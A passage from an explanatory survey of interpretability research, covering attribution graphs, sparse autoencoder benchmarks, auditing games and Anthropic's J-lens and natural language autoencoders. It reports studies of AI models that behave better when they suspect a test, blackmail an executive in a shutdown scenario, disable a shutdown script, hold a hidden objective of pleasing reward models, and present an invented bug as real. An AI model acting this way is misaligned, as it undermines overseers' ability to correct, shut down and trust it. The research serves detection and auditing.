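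They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" only to the letter B in the list of options. The new analysis found heads that attend to features marking an answer as correct, which were active on 1945. The researchers tested this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option, and report that the results supported the mechanism. These heads resemble the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, but the new analysis also offers an explanation of why they attend to the right option.

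This method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights, which also depend on the scores at every other position. Using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders also makes influences through the MLPs nonlinear, so a graph may apply only to inputs very close to the original prompt.

Two later projects look for patterns that hold beyond a single prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating attention heads in large models.

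### Errors, inactive features and long prompts

Error terms can hide the whole explanation. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with odd capitals and misspellings. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, probably because the transcoder had learned little about such text, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what caused the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

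The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what switched these features off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works only if someone thinks of a useful comparison, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

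Long prompts make the graphs unmanageable. At 235 active features per token, a 10-token prompt has 2,350 features and up to about 2.8 million feature pairs, while a 1,000-token prompt has 235,000 features and up to 28 billion pairs. Researchers can start from the answer and follow only the most influential features backward, which saves computing power but leaves more of the prompt unexplored. Tracing a long chain of reasoning is harder still, since each graph explains only one output token.

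### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and comparing graphs can make mechanisms look less general than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

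Feature splitting adds to the problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs may therefore contain different features that have the same function, which is why Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they find as a lower bound.

Researchers can also start with a feature and look for other places where the model uses it. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a general mechanism than another simple sum would be, because the citation contains no explicit addition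 problem.

### Numbers on a curve

Attribution graphs treat each feature as a separate item, which may poorly describe quantities that a model represents along a curve. Suppose a model places the last digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. A feature pointing toward 5 would read 1 for the digit 5 and 0.81 for 4 and 6. With a threshold of 0.9, it would respond only to 5. Ten such features could cover the circle, but a graph would show them as ten unrelated nodes, with no indication that they lie on a circle or that the model might add by rotation, as the small modular-addition transformer does.

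Ameisen and colleagues compare their results with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the shape of the representations and found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of a model's ability to add. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be artefacts of the repeating patterns in how models represent numbers. But a description based on repeating patterns is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for some important features in Haiku that respond to numbers starting with particular digits, such as 95.

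### Replications in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but Anthropic released a library that produces the same kind of graphs for open-weight models (*open source circuit tracing*). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *Circuit-Tracer*. It needs pre-trained transcoders, which can take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another open library for cross-layer transcoders.

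Interpreting the graphs still takes a lot of human work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the grouping and labelling.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), is the most informative test of the planning result. They traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each MLP. Ameisen also worked on the original method, so this is not a fully independent replication, but others can repeat the work.

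One of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks is to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take account of a word it hasn't yet written. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Its graphs contained features for the planned word, and suppressing these made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. Amplifying these features had a much weaker effect with all the others frozen, so the model appears to use intermediate features.

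In poetry, the larger Qwen models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme, and models often identified a rhyme in advance. But unlike Haiku, which wrote its line to fit "rabbit", they seldom wrote the rest of the line to fit the rhyme. The difference could come from size, training or features that the transcoders missed.

These results show why studies of planning need a capable model. In another task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". A researcher studying only those models would find no working plan to trace. Small models are still of some use, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the right features, and amplifying these features fivefold made them choose "an" more often in cases they had got wrong.

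Other abilities need less scale. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in their 18-layer model as in Haiku, though the patterns were clearer in Haiku. Both models also had features that respond to the same content in different languages, but languages overlapped more in Haiku, especially English and Chinese.

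## Comparative tests: does looking inside beat simpler methods?

Building an attribution graph requires a trained transcoder and a lot of human work, and a successful graph doesn't show that a simpler method would have failed. Since 2025, several groups have tested this directly. Some compared interpretability methods with baselines, meaning simple methods that could plausibly do the same task. Others tested investigators on models with a known circuit or a planted flaw, so that there was a right answer to find.

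### Steering toward 500 concepts, and detecting them

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks. Steering meant making a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction, and detection meant distinguishing passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Methods that needed labelled data had 144 example passages per concept.

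Another language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the grades with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. Steering too weakly leaves the concept out and steering too strongly ruins the answer, so for each concept they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

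The table gives averages over both models. The detection figure (AUC) is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
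| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest internal methods. It subtracts the average activation on passages without a concept from the average on passages with it, and uses the result as a direction. It was slightly better than prompting at detecting concepts, so looking inside the model worked at least as well for that task. For steering, prompting was far better than every method that works on activations.

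Much of the sparse autoencoders' trouble with detection came from the labels on their latents. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled passages to choose a latent instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, still only about as good as counting words. This didn't improve steering. The linear probe was also excellent at detection and very poor at steering, presumably because later layers respond little to its direction.

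Prompting's lead was larger on the larger model. Prompting averaged 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17 and ReFT-r1 fell slightly. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models usually follow instructions better, which makes prompting a harder baseline.

### Were they steering with the wrong latents?

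Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the latents were badly chosen. They found that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, but not both. Labels based on the passages that activate a latent describe only what it responds to. Arad and colleagues therefore scored each latent by its effect on the output and discarded those with low scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*.

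The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, their replication already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 came from something else. They suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the language model doing the grading may have been unstable. Their best averages also cover only the latents that passed the filter, whereas prompting's score of about 1.07 covers all the concepts.

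In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but prompting still worked better. They think prompting will be hard to match because developers train models to respond to prompts, and they describe steering as "controlled damage". They consider the latents more useful for research. If amplifying a latent produces the topic on its label, the label is probably right.

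Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to get around a restriction, because they can write text that overrides an instruction but can't directly switch off a steering vector. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering methods with a new objective on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The new objective substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Steering trained this way also kept suppressing a concept under jailbreaks (prompts written to override a model's instructions) that defeated suppression by prompting.

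### Probes with little or bad data

Sparse autoencoders ought to help most when labelled data are scarce, because a probe has little left to learn if one latent already represents the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the model's ordinary activations.

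With many probes and datasets, it would be easy to pick out a few wins after the fact. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who trains every available probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new data. They ran this procedure with and without the autoencoder probes. When data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without those probes.

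The extra probes also brought no benefit on average when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 percent of the data. In direct comparisons, an autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and it did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

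Researchers can use latents to see what a probe relies on. One probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used a latent for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's AUC on the altered test data by 0.024. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for misleading patterns and faulty labels in datasets, they found simpler methods could provide similar insights.

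Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached much the same conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Kramár and others, 2025). Google DeepMind's later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), explains that the team had expected a probe built from a few interpretable latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this expectation proved mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. The essay cites one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not in English text.

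These probing results are evidence against sparse autoencoders, not against looking inside models, because the winning probes also use activations. The tests also covered only concepts chosen in advance. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals of whether it can recall facts about a named person. When researchers can specify a concept, the team recommends building a labelled dataset instead.

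### Scoring methods on finding mechanisms

A method that loses to simpler ones at steering and probing could still be good at locating mechanisms, which *MIB* measures. The benchmark covers four tasks: completing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The table shows how often the benchmark's four main models answer correctly on some of these tasks.

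| Model | Names | Colour questions | Addition | Easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

GPT-2 small is useful for only one of these tasks, since a model that can't add has no working method of addition to find. But a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answers the colour questions perfectly, so they need much less scale than the Chinchilla study suggested. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion that smaller models had failed because they lacked suitable training data.

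To score a method for finding circuits, *MIB* takes the connections it ranks highest, starting with the top 0.1 percent and increasing to all of them. At each size, it measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (lead in the circuit − lead with everything ablated) / (lead in the whole model − lead with everything ablated)

The lead is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to an altered prompt. As an invented example, suppose the lead is 3 in the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit with a lead of 2.7 then has a faithfulness of 0.9. Another circuit, which leaves out heads that suppress the right name, might have a lead of 3.6 and a faithfulness of 1.2. This second circuit is better at the task but matches the model less closely. *MIB* therefore reports two scores, one that favours high faithfulness and another that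 penalises any distance from 1.

It also includes a fifth model, which the team trained to complete names using a circuit they had specified. With this model, they can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others.

The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, including attribution patching, and mask optimisation, which learns which connections a model can do without. *MIB* also tests whether methods can find where a model represents a specified intermediate result. The best method there was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from interventions whose correct outcome is known. Sparse autoencoder latents were no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector, which is a poor result in the residual stream because it has no natural units.

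Public tasks and metrics should also make results easier to check. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research along with their code and data, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90 percent of them. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, so the figure is a poor estimate of the failure rate in human researchers' work.

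### Auditing games

An auditing game is closer to the work safety researchers hope to do. One group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Three of the four teams that investigated it had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not discover the goal.

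This is the most striking result in favour of access to internals, but the fourth team also lacked the training data. Google DeepMind admires the study but points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Separating the two advantages would require a team with the data but not the weights.

Some audits have examined flaws that nobody planted. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. More realistic tests would have been the obvious alternative, but they are hard to build, partly because the model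 can recognise text written by a language model. Looking inside therefore helped, but the tool was one of the simplest available. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. Subtracting the vector could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour if the vector contained something related to misalignment, but Google DeepMind doubts this.

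In another case, researchers didn't need to look at the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems at a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. They first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

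Behavioural methods have also done well at extracting secrets that a model was trained to keep. According to Google DeepMind, the best method was to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let the model continue.

These audits give researchers a reason to study capable models, because some of the behaviour they want to explain doesn't occur in weaker ones. Google DeepMind says people had theorised about test awareness for years but had observed hardly any such behaviour before 2025. Researchers can now train similar behaviour into open models, which gives them a known answer to check their findings against. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, because the narrow, recent training that installs it could leave an unusually clear trace. Google DeepMind accepts such models for testing tools on a specific problem, but considers them, along with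 toy models and GPT-2 small, too artificial for open-ended exploration.

### Is complete understanding worth pursuing?

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

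The team's main complaint is that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders more accurate without making them less sparse. In hindsight, it couldn't tell how a somewhat smaller error affected their usefulness, and it learned far more by trying them on tasks. It now recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most tasks), finding a measurable version of it in today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. It supports using a more complicated method if the simple ones fail and the complicated one works.

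The team also thinks complete reverse engineering is still far off, citing superposition, self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and agents that take many steps and use outside tools. In its view, networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The field's successes have come from the legible part. The team wants researchers to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, but doesn't call for that work to stop.

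Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal the same month. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal opinion, compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. He likens mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks this matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming against its developers.

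Gao also worries about future systems that differ from current ones. He expects many pragmatic methods to fail eventually, and thinks researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

He disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or scramble everything that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant, and measure how much performance drops. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He sees progress on the weaker tests. His team can explain some behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although only in models it trained to be sparse. The heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, which produces behaviour of roughly similar complexity,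 have 1,664 channels.

Both sides want some of each kind of research, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. They disagree about whether full understanding is worth pursuing when partial tools already work. Google DeepMind thinks the Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that a team can solve an important problem while understanding very little of the model. Gao would presumably answer that nobody can predict when the steering vector used there will stop working. An example of researchers reaching a wrong conclusion about a deployed model with a partial tool, then correcting it with a fuller account of the model's mechanism, would support his view, but his essay doesn't give one.

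One reply to Gao's essay agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott that a person probably couldn't understand a whole large model. It adds that even answering one specific question reliably requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. If the ambitious side settles for good but fallible arguments instead, its programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Another reply supports Gao, arguing that training a model against a warning signal also encourages it to hide whatever triggers the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder for the model to evade and would give developers more ways to fix the cause.

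Critics of the pragmatic programme also object to how it measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat black-box baselines selects for work that passes the test, which may not be the work that produced understanding. Some benefits of understanding are also not measured by any benchmark. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, whose discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

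The two programmes also need different models. Google DeepMind's approach favours models near the frontier, where the troubling behaviour occurs. Gao wants a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and expects researchers to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

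## Investigations of frontier models: long reasoning, agents and unstated thoughts

A typical experiment on GPT-2 small concerns one predicted word. A frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and as an agent it also runs programs, searches the web and responds to the results. Some frontier models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They can also work out intermediate steps without writing them down. These behaviours make the most capable models especially hard to explain.

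### From one token to a long run

An attribution graph explains one output token and treats everything before it as input. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens and then deletes the wrong file. The graph for "delete" might lead back to a plan in the first 500 tokens, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote that plan. To explain that, a researcher would have to find the plan's tokens among the 5,000 and compute another graph for each one.

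Randomness makes this harder, because the program running a model usually picks each token partly at random, and a run is only one of many that could have followed the same prompt. If each token had a 99.9 percent chance of coming out the same the second time, a 5,000-token run would repeat exactly only 0.7 percent of the time. A researcher who ablates a component and gets a different ending therefore needs many runs with and without the ablation. Tools can amplify small differences between runs, because a slightly different command to an outside program can return a very different result.

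Studying sentences instead of tokens can make a long run manageable. *Thought Anchors* (2025) meas​ures a sentence's influence by having a reasoning model continue a solution many times from the same point. It then compares the final answers when the model writes that sentence with those when it writes something with a different meaning. If, for example, 80 percent of the continuations are right with the sentence and 50 percent without it, the sentence raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The most influential sentences tended to be those that made a plan or went back over an earlier step. Because this method doesn't use activations, it can identify which written steps matter but not how the model produced them.

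In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) also use a longer unit, but apply it to the model's internals. They introduce "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which take a whole conversation turn as the unit.

Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what a model computes. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of numbers at every position. At later positions, the model can use attention to retrieve what it computed earlier, whether or not it put that into words. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for turning these activations into a form people can read.

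### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It looks for concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, even if it never does so in the current text. Unlike the logit lens, it first measures how to translate each layer's format into that of the last one:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a token position.
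2. Calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would alter the final residual stream at that position and every later one. The result is a matrix of sensitivities called the Jacobian.
3. Average these matrices over the positions in 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J for the layer.
4. To read a new activation h from that layer, multiply it by J and then apply the unembedding matrix U as usual.

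scores = U × normalise(J h)

The output is a ranked list of tokens. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, which a middle layer stores in the opposite order from the last layer. The activation is (0.5, 2), and the unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "nine" and (0, 1) for "wall". Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "nine" a score of 1 and "wall" a score of 2. J swaps the activation's two numbers, so the J-lens gives "nine" a score of 4 and "wall" a score of 0.5.

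Averaging over many texts matters because the Jacobian for one text also reflects how the model uses a concept in that text. These particular uses should mostly cancel, leaving the general tendency to say the word. The method also needs relatively few numbers. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-70B, the matrix for each layer has 67 million, a tiny fraction of what a large sparse autoencoder needs.

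In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it changed to the next piece of "crookedly". The output contained only the sentence.

The researchers intervened to test whether the model uses the listed words, since a plausible list doesn't show that it does. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part built from J-lens directions and a remainder, then replaced one part or the other with the matching part of a different concept, at equal strength. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59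 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The directions' effects on reasoning are more surprising. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and find an answer in a passage. But on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the heaviest version of this ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

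The ablation hurt performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If they are right, the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, and a model that can do without written reasoning will be harder to monitor by reading its output.

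They also tested the prediction that, if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should change its behaviour even when it isn't interrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections in answer to questions inserted partway through tasks. They then tested it, without such questions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 for admitting the bug was invented to 1 for presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same ablation left the model without this training at 0.25. On a second honesty test, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

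The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model's representations have some of the same functions, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also do not know how the workspace depends on model size, although the readouts picked up silent tasks more often in larger models.

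### Noise, missing words and the J++ lens

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Most readouts from the first third of the layers are noise, and some later ones also make no sense. The method also doesn't show how the words in a readout are related. The relation is easy to guess for "spider", "legs" and "eight", but a list containing "user", "lie" and "detect" could describe several different thoughts.

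The J-lens can also miss some behaviours entirely. Automatic tasks seem to bypass the representations it reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might do the same. They therefore don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

Other researchers have examined the J-lens's averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around a particular activation, but the J-lens applies one average to every activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for most of the sensitivity, so including the rest adds noise. Using only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions considerably improved the readouts.

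The same analysis finds that the J-lens favours tokens the model will produce soon. This could be a serious limitation with agents, because the J-lens might barely detect a plan that the model will carry out 3,000 tokens later.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved J-lens, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They too blame noisy positions. Their method sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also calculates gradients differently and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. It still reads out only single tokens, a restriction that Barez and colleagues note in the original J-lens and its predecessors.

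### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's other method describes an activation in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and it estimates the original activation from the description alone.

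Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.2, and the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean. The score is then 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

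The two copies could develop a private code, because the score does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from ordinary language. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

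The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description of the model's activation already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description therefore contained something the model was using, though the edit sometimes produced strange lines.

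Other parts of the descriptions are false. If a text refers to a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions rather than details.

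A high score may also come largely from repeating the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. That version's descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. The paper does not describe this as a major problem at present, because results on its other tests of the descriptions did not get clearly worse.

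For safety work, though, the score could hide a serious omission. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in an activation. A natural language autoencoder that scores 0.8 leaves 20 percent unexplained, so it could in principle omit everything the J-lens measures. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description can identify one activation among many without explaining what the model does with it.

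Both methods have produced results on the model with a hidden objective that Anthropic used in its auditing game. The J-lens readouts included "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the J-lens readouts of a comparison model without the objective, or in the logit lens readouts of the model with it. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and most of the J-lens readout was ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

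Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents investigating a version of the same model. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. The human teams that won the original game had both the weights and the data, so the new result is better evidence that internal access alone can help, although the flaw was still a planted one.

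### Suspicion of being tested

In an earlier audit, Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's test awareness with a steering vector. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with the J-lens. In their scenario, an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything, the J-lens readouts contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

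The researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens of the second kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 71 percent of runs before ablation and 3 percent after. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or 7 percent. The true rate before ablation could have been up to about 2 percent, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

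Suspicion therefore seems to have prevented some of the blackmail. The model still refrained from blackmail in 93 percent of the ablated runs, often giving ethical reasons, so suspicion wasn't the main restraint. The ablation may have removed more than suspicion, since a model presumably uses a direction for "fake" to judge many things besides tests.

In most of the normal runs, the model's suspicion was already clear from its reasoning. The J-lens was useful mainly because it let the researchers remove the suspicion and measure what it had been preventing. Internal methods are more useful for detection when the model doesn't state its suspicion, but then there is nothing to check their results against.

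Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this lack of ground truth and rely on indirect checks. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders mentioned test awareness more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and rewriting an evaluation to be more realistic made the mentions less frequent. Both results would be expected if the method detects suspicion in the model, but the verbaliser could also produce them by itself. It is a copy of a model that can recognise tests, so given an activation that encodes an artificial-looking text, it might describe a suspicion that the original model never had. An intervention that changes behaviour, as in the blackmail experiment, is stronger evidence.

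A single word can be just as hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the readouts. The word "damn" also appeared in 82 percent of trials with the finished model, compared with 30 percent with the same model before its training as an assistant. They tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure, but say they haven't shown that the failure caused the word to appear, and the instruction alone might have done so.

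### Reconstructing what went wrong

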